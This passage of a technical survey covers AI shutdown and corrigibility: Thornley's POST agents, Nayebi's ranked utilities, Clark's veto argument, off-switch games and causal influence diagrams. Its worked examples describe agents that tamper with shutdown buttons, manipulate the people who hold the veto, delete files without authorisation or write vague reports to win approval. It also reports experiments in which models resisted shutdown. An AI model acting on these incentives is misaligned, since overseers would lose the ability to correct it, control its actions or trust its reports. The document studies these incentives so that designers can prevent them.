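- if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z;
- it prefers a higher chance of the better of two options;
- it does not mind if probability moves between options it is indifferent between;
- it plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards;
- it does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

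Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Suppose finishing is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, and the chance of a press is 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent it, 0.3 if it leaves the button alone and 0.6 if it tries to press the button. The expected utilities of these options are 9.2, 7.6 and 5.2 respectively.

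The agent stays neutral only if the two outcomes are exactly equal. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, traces this to the assumption that preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short run and a long one, any improvement to the long run, however small, makes the agent prefer it. Thornley therefore proposes training agents with incomplete preferences.

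The proposal is called POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

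Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with ice cream. A customer chooses at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. No single utility scale can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mints, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint. If the mint were made bad enough, for example by adding raisins, the customer would always choose pistachio. A POST agent, by contrast, never prefers one trajectory to another of a different length, however much either is improved or worsened.

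An agent rarely knows how long it will run. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores its own effect on the probability of each possible run length. It acts as if it were certain that it could not change when it is shut down.

Suppose that tampering with the button lowers utility by 0.1 and cuts the chance of shutdown from 0.3 to 0.01. An ordinary agent's expected utility is 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 1.9 = 9.82 if it tampers and 7.6 if it leaves the button alone, so it tampers. A neutral agent gives the long and short runs the same weights, say 0.7 and 0.3, whether or not it tampers. Tampering then scores 0.7 × 9.9 + 0.3 × 1.9 = 7.5, which is less than 7.6, so it leaves the button alone.

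This holds for almost any other goals the agent has. Even an agent that only wants more paperclips would not give anything up to avoid shutdown. Thornley argues that this makes POST easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown, which depends on what people count as resistance. For example, an agent is resisting if it keeps running by manipulating its user, but not if it keeps running because she is satisfied with it.

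The training method gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length and prevents it from seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Its best policy is then to choose among lengths at random. Thornley and others found that the method worked well in simple reinforcement learning agents. In *Towards shutdownable agents*, agents trained this way were also significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down, even in environments unlike those they had trained in, though this is a weaker result than the neutrality in the theory.

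One objection is that other agents could exploit incomplete preferences. A customer holding mint with chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up with a flavour she likes less than the one she started with. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's choice then depends on its past, but Thornley's proposal requires only that designers can train an agent to do it.

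Like the compensated agent, a neutral agent does not repair the shutdown button if doing so lowers its score. With the same fixed weights, giving up 0.1 to repair the button lowers the score from 7.6 to 7.5. Thornley limits the proposal to shutdown and does not claim that it delivers the rest of corrigibility.

Thorstad doubts that the theorem shows shutdown to be as difficult as it seems. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something he picks up on a walk than not, but drops it when asked. The dog's general preference does not settle what he prefers after the request. An agent could likewise prefer finishing to stopping in general, but prefer stopping once its principal asks. Some versions of this reply reject Thornley's assumption that the agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad does not challenge the other five assumptions.

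Thorstad also argues that solutions such as POST carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make the agent worse at its work. Whether they are worth using depends partly on how strongly agents resist shutdown without them. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the prompt told them how to shut themselves down.

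The models had been told to finish the problems, so the experiment partly measured which of two instructions they prioritised. The three most resistant models all date from 2025. Nobody in the test would have been harmed if the models had carried on.

### Nayebi's ranked utilities

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that no single reward stream can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment where an agent can shut down, rewrite its own reward, or reach catastrophes that its reward function mistakenly rates as good. Nayebi instead proposes scoring five things separately and adding them up with very unequal weights.

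In the one-step version, the agent can act at once, which disables the off switch. It can also propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the agent off, or it can switch itself off. The agent and the human may each see only part of the situation.

| Component, in order of rank | How it scores the agent | Weight in the storage example |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting; −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | 803 |
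| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before; down to −1 if not | 500 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement it makes is true; −1 otherwise | 402 |
| Caution | 0 if it leaves a set of other measures unchanged, such as the power supply; down to −1 if not | 401 |
| Task | The ordinary utility of the outcome, between −B and B | 1 |

The weights in the last column come from Nayebi's three conditions. Write α₁ to α₅ for the weights in order and c for the size of the smallest caution penalty an action can incur. The weights must fall from α₁ to α₅, and

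α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

In the storage example, B must be at least 200 because deleting a folder that someone needs scores −200. If c is 1 and the task weight is 1, the weights in the table just satisfy the conditions.

Under these conditions, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working, makes only true statements and keeps its impact to a minimum. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. To prove that it waits, Nayebi takes any policy that sometimes doesn't wait and replaces those moves with waiting. Even if everything else goes as badly as possible, the total rises by at least 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ for each move replaced, which is 1 with the weights above. The proof needs no separate condition for switch access, since an agent that always waits never touches the switch.

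The original agent in the storage example asked only to find out whether anyone needed the folder. Nayebi's agent gains 1,606 on deference by waiting, so it asks for approval even when it has no facts left to learn.

The ranking is still a weighted sum, so it holds only while the task is worth no more than B. If the space were worth 5,000 to tonight's run and the agent expected the user to refuse, then under the weights above it would prefer to delete the folder without waiting. A designer has to know the largest possible gain in advance or cap it.

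The agent also accepts approval from whoever is at the switch, whether or not that person has the right to give it. Because it picks the true, low-impact message that leads to the best task result, it can still favour the facts most likely to win approval.

Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm. Suppose an action is worth −2 and shutdown −1, and the human approves everything. The agent waits, tells the truth, gets approval and takes the action, although shutdown would have been better. To guarantee that people do not lose on average, Nayebi assumes that the human always switches the agent off when she expects shutdown to be better, and that shutdown is not harmful on average.

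A real agent would have to learn the five scores, and would make errors. Nayebi bounds the chance of failure in one step by the size of the errors multiplied by the sum of 1/Δ over three safety margins, where each Δ is the amount by which the weights exceed the worst case. The weights in the table give margins of 1, 3 and 1, so a combined error of 0.03, which is tiny relative to scores in the hundreds, allows a failure rate of up to 7%. Wider margins would lower this bound only if the errors did not grow with them.

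The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds, because a large reward later can outweigh a penalty now. Nayebi requires each margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total the agent can score in one round and γ is the discount factor. Raising the weights also raises M, so this requirement can be met only when γ is below 1/3 if c is 1, and below a smaller number if c is smaller. At 1/3, a reward two rounds away counts for a ninth as much as the same reward now, a discount too steep for most long tasks. For higher values of γ, Nayebi relies on clipping rewards to a narrower range.

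The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.3, the ten-round bound is about 72,600 times the one-round bound. Nayebi separately bounds gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent commits none of the failures, the chance that this measure ever exceeds λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.9 and ten rounds, this bound is 96%, so it rules out very little.

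The condition for net benefit over many rounds is stricter still. It requires the expected task utility after any safe history to be at least B, which is also the maximum task utility. Even when the expected utility equals B, Nayebi's formula allows no error.

Nayebi defines the action of creating an agent so that the new agent inherits its creator's five utilities. An attacker could overwrite them, so Nayebi asks if anyone could then check whether an arbitrary agent would ever violate corrigibility. No algorithm can do this for every agent. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that does nothing while the program runs and violates corrigibility if it finishes. An algorithm that could check every agent could therefore determine whether any program eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

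Evaluators can still verify a particular design. Nayebi also proves that a checker can efficiently test an arbitrary agent over a limited number of future steps, with a small chance of error. An evaluator can therefore certify an agent's behaviour over a stated period, but no general method can certify it for all time.

### Human override as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a good enough goal would not make an agent accept oversight if deference has no weight of its own. Let X* be what the agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, v the probability that somebody does, and L the loss when that happens. The agent then expects X* − vL, which is 10 − 0.3 × 8 = 7.6 in the button example. Lowering v raises this value whatever the task is. Clark admits that this is almost true by definition once the conditions are in place. Clark also admits that Thornley had already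 proved that agents often have a reason to control the button, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so.

Clark adds that an agent whose goal is human welfare cannot achieve it by getting rid of humans, but it can still gain by making itself indispensable or by influencing the people who hold the veto so that they never use it.

Whether it acts on this depends on the price. Clark values each response at

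R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

where q is the chance of success, Δ the gain from success, c the cost of trying (not the caution penalty above), p the chance of provoking an intervention, d′ the loss if that happens, and d the loss the agent already expects, vL. Suppose the agent could cut v from 0.3 to 0.1, for a gain of 1.6, with an even chance of success and a cost of 0.1. Let d′ be 9. If the chance of provoking an intervention is 10%, R is 0.04 and the attempt just pays. At 20% it is −0.62, and the agent does better to accept the veto. So overseers can remove the incentive to act, in this case, by getting better at noticing manipulation.

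A welfare goal should count the harm done to the people the agent manipulates. Clark assumes that about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people hold the veto over frontier AI. If manipulation harms only them, it reduces humanity's welfare by at most about 2.5 parts in a million, which gives the agent little reason to avoid it. The harm would be far larger under a theory of welfare on which everyone loses when nobody can really overrule the agent. A goal that forbade manipulation, rather than weighing it against other effects on welfare, would also solve this problem.

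Overseers may also stop using the veto for a good reason, because they have watched the agent closely and come to trust it. Clark notes that they cannot distinguish the two cases by the agent's behaviour. An evaluator would need to know whether the agent had interfered with the information on which the overseers based their trust.

Clark's argument applies only to agents that have complete preferences and see no corrective value in an intervention. Clark acknowledges that the first condition excludes Thornley's POST agents. He also concedes that an agent may prefer to leave the veto in place if it is unsure of its goal or expects overseers to catch its mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes up the case of uncertainty, treating shutdown as part of a game in which the human sends the machine both a shutdown instruction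 and information about her preferences.

An agent can be sure of its goal and still have this reason to defer. In the button example, suppose the programmers press the button only when the agent is about to fail, so that carrying on would be worth 0 instead of 10. Disabling the button is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, less than the 7.6 from leaving it alone. If some presses would instead interrupt good work, the agent does better to leave the button alone when it expects more than 80% of presses to prevent a failure.

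## Permission as evidence of what the human wants: the off-switch game

An agent might leave its shutdown button alone because a press would show that its work was about to fail. Such an agent is learning from the people who control the button. Assistance games base the agent's whole design on this kind of learning. The agent's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, which it does not fully know, and it treats her orders, approvals and refusals as evidence of them.

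### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually by assuming that she acts optimally for it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) see two flaws in building a helpful robot this way. First, if the robot adopted the reward function it inferred from a person making her morning coffee, it would want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have some. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as she can teaches the robot less than she would by explaining the steps and showing it where she keeps the spare coffee.

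They therefore define a game between a human and a robot, which can be any AI agent:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S, T and γ are the states, transition function and discount factor of an MDP, except that T now depends on the actions of both players. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot. Θ is a set of possible descriptions of what the human wants, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward if θ is the true description. P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and each θ. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot a reason to learn.

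In one example, the human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.52 and that the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expected her to choose this way would learn only that θ is above 0.5 and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot understands that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her choice reduces the value of her own items by 0.04 but increases the value of the robot's by 3.2.

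Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a POMDP in which the hidden state includes θ. The robot then needs only the current state and its belief about θ, so it can discard the record of what the human approved, as the textbook agents in the first section can.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to shutdown. The robot is considering an action whose utility to the human is U. She knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes and wait. If it waits, she either switches it off or lets it act.

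| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human lets the robot act when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth U or 0, whichever is greater. That is at least as good as acting at once, which is worth U, and at least as good as switching off, which is worth 0. Since this holds for every value of U, it also holds on average. If the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both. Its incentive to wait, Δ, is the gap between waiting and the better of the other two moves:

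Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) = min{E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]}

The first term in the final brackets is the good the robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. The proof holds even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good, because the human stops the robot only when it is wrong.

Waiting benefits the robot only if her decision to press the switch depends on U. If she pressed it with a fixed probability, waiting would give the robot only a fraction of U on average, which is never better than both acting and switching off. The first shutdown-button calculations in the previous section assumed that the programmers had a 0.3 chance of pressing the button whatever the agent was doing, so the agent could learn nothing from whether they pressed it.

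### When the agent stops asking

The storage example, in which an agent may delete another team's old folder, has the same three moves. Let q = 1 − p be the probability that nobody needs the folder. Deleting at once is worth 10q − 200(1 − q), and asking somebody who always answers correctly is worth 10q − 1.

If asking were free, the incentive to ask would be the smaller of 10q and 200(1 − q), which is never negative. It is greatest, at about 9.5, when q is about 95%, where the agent would have no preference between deleting the folder and leaving it if it couldn't ask. But asking carries a penalty of 1, so the agent asks only when both terms are above 1, which means q is between 10% and 99.5%, as in the first section. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the game's main results hold only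 if human feedback is free.

Suppose the agent puts q at 99% and is about to ask. It then finds a log showing that nobody has opened the folder for two years, which raises q to 99.7%, and it deletes the folder without asking. The other team has not agreed to anything in the meantime, so if the agent lacked authorisation at 99%, it still lacks it at 99.7%.

The agent treats a reply only as evidence about whether anyone needs the folder, so it also has no preference for asking the person entitled to decide. A colleague who knows whether the team uses the folder is as good a source as the team's manager. If the manager doesn't know, the agent gains nothing by asking her, even though only she can permit the deletion.

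Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn enough about U from them and then decide for itself.

A designer could keep the agent asking by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, for example by capping q at 99% so that it never reaches the threshold. But when the true figure is 99.9%, deleting at once is worth 9.79 and asking is worth 8.99, so each question loses 0.8. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that level strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

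### Humans who answer wrongly

A robot that is certain of U has a reason to wait for the human's decision only if she is perfectly rational. If she can make mistakes, her decision can only make the result worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler could not tell a fault from normal driving, so offering him an off switch would be irresponsible.

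They model human error by letting the probability that she allows the action rise smoothly with its utility:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

When β is close to 0 she is almost always right, and when it is very large she answers at random. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her answer depends closely on U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

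In this model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Someone who wrongly refuses 5% of harmless deletions, each worth 10, has a β of about 3.4. With that β, she would approve a deletion worth −200 less than once in a trillion trillion times. The model therefore does not describe a tired employee who approves requests without reading them, because her mistakes don't become rarer as the stakes rise.

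Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any pattern of errors and any belief about U. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average utility when good, its average utility when bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Waiting is worth

P(good) × P(she allows it, if good) × average gain + P(bad) × P(she allows it, if bad) × average loss

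where the average loss is a negative number. The theorem as published has the wrong probability in the second product, but the last line of the proof has the right one.

Suppose q is 90%, and the person the agent asks wrongly approves 10% of harmful deletions and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones. Asking is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 − 1 = 5.55, compared with 8 if she never made mistakes. Deleting without asking is worth −11, so the agent still asks.

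| q | Delete at once | Ask someone infallible | Ask someone fallible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −11.00 | 8.00 | 5.55 |
| 99% | 7.90 | 8.90 | 8.21 |
| 99.5% | 8.95 | 8.95 | 8.35 |
| 99.9% | 9.79 | 8.99 | 8.47 |

Her mistakes narrow the range in which the agent asks to values of q between about 71% and 99.2%. Above that range, it deletes the folder without asking. Below it, the agent leaves the folder alone, because the risk that she wrongly approves the deletion outweighs the space that deleting it might free. So the agent may stop consulting her because it thinks she is unreliable, even though she still has the right to decide.

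A defender of assistance games could reply that people care about being asked, and that θ can include this. Suppose the human loses 2 whenever the agent deletes something without asking. If she is infallible, the agent then always prefers asking to deleting at once, because the loss from asking is only 1. If she is fallible, the agent must also consider her wrong refusals. When it is certain that a deletion is harmless and would gain G, asking is worth 0.95G − 1 and deleting unasked is worth G − 2, so it deletes without asking once G is above 20. As with the penalty for unauthorised deletion in the first section, a large enough gain outweighs the human's wish to be asked.

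Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, partly address human error. Earlier methods for solving these games searched every possible rule by which the human might turn θ into an action. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules. Because the human knows everything relevant, Malik and colleagues could reduce the computation by an exponential factor without losing the best solution. Their method also doesn't assume she is rational, so a designer can use a more realistic model of her behaviour, though the designer still has to find an accurate one.

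### An agent that can overrule a refusal

In the off-switch game, a robot that has chosen to wait cannot act once the human refuses. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that can disobey. At each step, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to follow the order. The paper defines the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as the expected extra reward from using its own judgement instead.

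"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best robot averages over the possible values of θ, which represents the human's preferences, given her orders so far, and picks the action that is best for that average. If its model of her is correct, its expected utility is never lower than that of a robot that always obeys. The two robots behave identically only if she is perfectly rational. As the best robot learns more about her preferences, the probability that it follows an order approaches the probability that the order was the best one.

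Suppose that in the storage example with the fallible human, q is 99.9%, a company rule forces the agent to ask anyway, and she says no. She refuses 5% of harmless deletions and 90% of harmful ones, so her refusal lowers q only to about 98.2%. Deleting the folder is then worth about 6.3, and obeying her is worth 0. An agent that treats the refusal only as evidence therefore deletes the folder, even though she has withheld permission.

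Milli and colleagues do not recommend building such robots now, because a robot's model of a person is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In their simulations, θ gives the weight the human puts on each of an action's features. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed too often, but still did better than one that always obeyed. When the model left out features the human cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than the always-obedient one. For example, if an agent's model covered disk space and file age but not who owned each folder, orders to leave other teams' folders alone would look like mistakes to it.

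"Should Robots be Obedient?" suggests two precautions. First, the robot can ignore its prior beliefs and estimate the human's preferences, θ, as whichever value makes her orders most probable. If she makes occasional errors of the kind in the off-switch model, this robot follows her first order whenever the best robot would, and misjudging how error-prone she is does not change its behaviour. Second, the robot can obey every order for an initial period while checking whether its model would have led it to do the same. If the model often disagrees with her orders, it is probably missing a feature she cares about, and the robot continues to obey. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

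### Errors in the reward model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how the check can fail. Suppose a robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, and the robot always performs the bad one when it acts for itself. During the trial period the human keeps ordering the good action. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the check and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders for ever.

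His main example is a robot with a mistake in its reward function. The robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky route is therefore worth 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the robot which route to take. In one case in ten, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot values the risky route at 2 + 52θ and prefers it whatever θ is and whatever the human tells it.

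The error does damage only when θ is 1, and the two coincide in 5% of cases. These cases lower the average by 2.5. Even with perfect instructions, the human gets 2 in half of all cases, 1 in 45% and −50 in 5%, for an average of −1.05. A shutdown command does not help, because the faulty robot expects to do well by carrying on. It is uncertain about θ but certain of the formula that turns θ into reward, so her order gives it no reason to question that formula.

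Carey then has the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands. The human orders the safe route and, if the robot takes the risky one, tells it to shut down before it does any harm. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. Once told to shut down, the robot has to stop, whatever it believes about what she wants.

The faulty robot can still defeat this arrangement if it finds a route that avoids the place where she can stop it, and the loss of 2.5 then returns. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working robot shut down, so nobody gains anything. Utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if the robot gains slightly, for example by reusing the button's parts.

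Carey still thinks a design within the assistance-game framework could probably meet three conditions, even when the reward function is wrong: a small, verified module overrides the robot when it receives a shutdown command, the robot has no incentive to remove the module, and the robot has some incentive to keep it. He does not supply such a design.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem still holds for a robot whose reward model is correct. But a shutdown button is most useful when something has already gone wrong, and their proof does not cover many of those cases.

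### When the agent knows things the human does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues instead study a game in which the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. Even though both want the same thing, the human is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty, the best policy may still be for the robot to act without asking.

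The paper's first example also involves deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

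If the agent always asks, the human can't infer from a request which code it has. She does best to refuse on version 1.0, where agreeing would give an average payoff of −1, and to agree on version 2.0. The overall average payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, she can infer from a request that it has the newer code, so she agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on 1.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

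Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is an optimal policy if the human's information covers everything useful in the agent's, and that never asking is optimal if the agent's information covers everything useful in the human's. Even so, giving the human more information can make the agent ask less often. In a second example, the operating system has three versions. When the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the agent always to ask, and the average payoff is 1. When she can see the whole number, the best policy is for the agent to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

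Letting the agent send messages to the human can likewise make it ask more or less often. If it can tell her everything it has seen, always asking is again an optimal policy. But if it can choose from only a limited set of messages, adding one more to the set can turn an agent that always asks into one that hardly ever does.

Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, such as authorisation. These policies can therefore be objectionable even though they give her the highest possible payoff. The agent that runs the older code without asking is cooperating with her as well as it can, but the model does not represent whether she agreed to this.

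Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the agent's decision to ask. Giving her more information can lower the payoff, so the agent may have a reason to keep her less informed. This conflicts with oversight, because she needs information to notice what to correct. They leave open how often such examples arise in practice.

### More than one agent

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extend the off-switch game to two agents. Each agent can take one of two actions, α or β, or ask the human to choose for it. Under the paper's definition, the system is corrigible if its only equilibrium is for both agents to ask. In an equilibrium, neither agent would gain by changing its strategy while the other agent keeps its own.

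In one of their cases, two industrial robots share the human's goal but do not know which of them should work on which resource. The right allocation is worth 4 and the worst is worth 1. If the two possibilities are equally likely and neither robot asks, the best they can do is both choose α, which averages 3. Suppose the human picks the best available option with probability r and the worst otherwise. If both robots ask, the expected value is 4r + (1 − r), which exceeds 3 only when r is above two-thirds. Each robot separately faces the same threshold, so neither would gain by acting alone when r is above it.

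Here a better supervisor makes the agents more willing to ask, but that can change when the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict. Dable-Heath and colleagues model agents that are unsure which of two games they are playing. In the first, each agent has a best action regardless of what the other does. The second resembles rock-paper-scissors, in that each agent's best action depends on what the other does. Under some beliefs about which game they are in, an agent asks more often as the human becomes less rational, so training supervisors better might lead some agents to consult them less. Under other beliefs both agents still ask, and Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest that designers aim for those.

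In their last case, one agent defends a computer network and another attacks it. Only the defender can ask the human, who sees the attacker's move before she answers. If she is fully rational and on the defender's side, the defender has an incentive to ask whenever it is unsure which of its moves would work better against the attack. If she answers at random, it is at best indifferent between asking and acting alone, and if she always picks the worse move, it never asks. The more moves there are to choose from, the more a given rate of human error discourages asking. A real network offers far more than two moves, and a defender might decide to interfere with critical systems to remove an intruder, so it may be least inclined to ask when a mistake would do the most harm.

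## The human's decision in the world model: causal influence diagrams

An agent that asks for approval usually writes the request, so it can influence the answer. In the original off-switch game this doesn't matter, because the human already knows what the action is worth to her. Causal influence diagrams represent her decision as another variable that the agent's actions can change, and show when the agent could gain by changing it.

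### Nodes and arrows

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node is something the agent chooses, and a utility node is something it tries to maximise. Chance nodes, which the paper calls structure nodes, cover everything else, including other people's choices. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node means the agent can see the value of the node it comes from when it decides.

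To calculate with a diagram, a modeller gives each chance and utility node a function that sets its value from a random factor and the values of the nodes pointing to it. Decision nodes have no function until the agent supplies one, which is its policy.

Suppose that in the storage example the agent has to describe the old folder to a human reviewer, who then allows or refuses the deletion. The company gives the agent 10 points for each approved deletion, hoping that this will teach it to ask. The diagram is

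Folder → Report → Approval → Deletion → Score

Report is the decision node and Score is the utility node. The first arrow means the agent can see the folder's details before it writes.

The reviewer approves 40% of the time if the agent reports that the folder belongs to another team, and 90% of the time if it writes only "old temporary files". The agent averages 4 points with the full report and 9 with the vague one, so it does better by being vague.

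### Control incentives

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X as decision d would have made it] ≠ E[U]

for some decision d that the agent could have taken. In the example, the best report is the vague one, which earns 9. If the agent sent it but the reviewer responded as she would have to the full report, the agent would earn 4. These differ, so the agent has a control incentive on her approval.

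An evaluator can often check for this from the diagram alone, without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is or whether it is harmful. For example, an agent scored on the true value of each deletion would also have a path through approval, but it could gain by describing the folder accurately.

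The path must start from the agent's decision. An earlier definition lacked this condition and so, according to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), included events that the agent could not feasibly bring about. For instance, the storage agent would earn more with a lenient reviewer, but if it cannot influence who reviews its requests, it has no control incentive on the choice of reviewer.

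Everitt and colleagues also define a response incentive, which exists on a variable when every optimal policy depends on that variable. For a shutdown button, a designer wants a response incentive without a control incentive, so that the agent responds to the button but gains nothing by influencing whether anyone presses it.

Removing a control incentive may require a different objective. Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender system that gets more clicks by stirring up its users' emotions, which makes the users easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from each user's original preferences. The storage company could score each request by whether a model predicts that the reviewer would approve it after inspecting the folder herself. Her actual approval would not affect the score. But if the company trained that model on approvals she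 gave because reports were vague, the agent would still earn points for requests she would have refused after inspecting the folder.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use these diagrams to define a variant of corrigibility. Their basic diagram is

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the agent does before the human decides whether to stop it, H is her request (H = 0 is a request to shut down), and D₂ is the agent's response. S indicates whether the agent and any other agents it has created shut down (S = 0 means they do). U is the human's utility, with zero as the neutral level. Because D₂ and S are separate, the model can represent an agent that tries to stop but has already handed its work to another agent that won't.

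A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- it is obedient, meaning that P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where "do" sets the request from outside, whatever the human would otherwise have asked for;
- it ensures that the human is vigilant, meaning that she requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, E[U] is lower than it would be with S = 0;
- it is cautious, meaning that E[U] would be at least zero if the agent shut down.

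Without the third condition, an agent could make itself indispensable, and a vigilant human would then have no reason to stop it.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable policy gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. When carrying on looks worse to her than stopping, she asks the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping on average. The policy therefore does at least as well as always shutting down, which gives an expected utility of at least zero because the agent is cautious.

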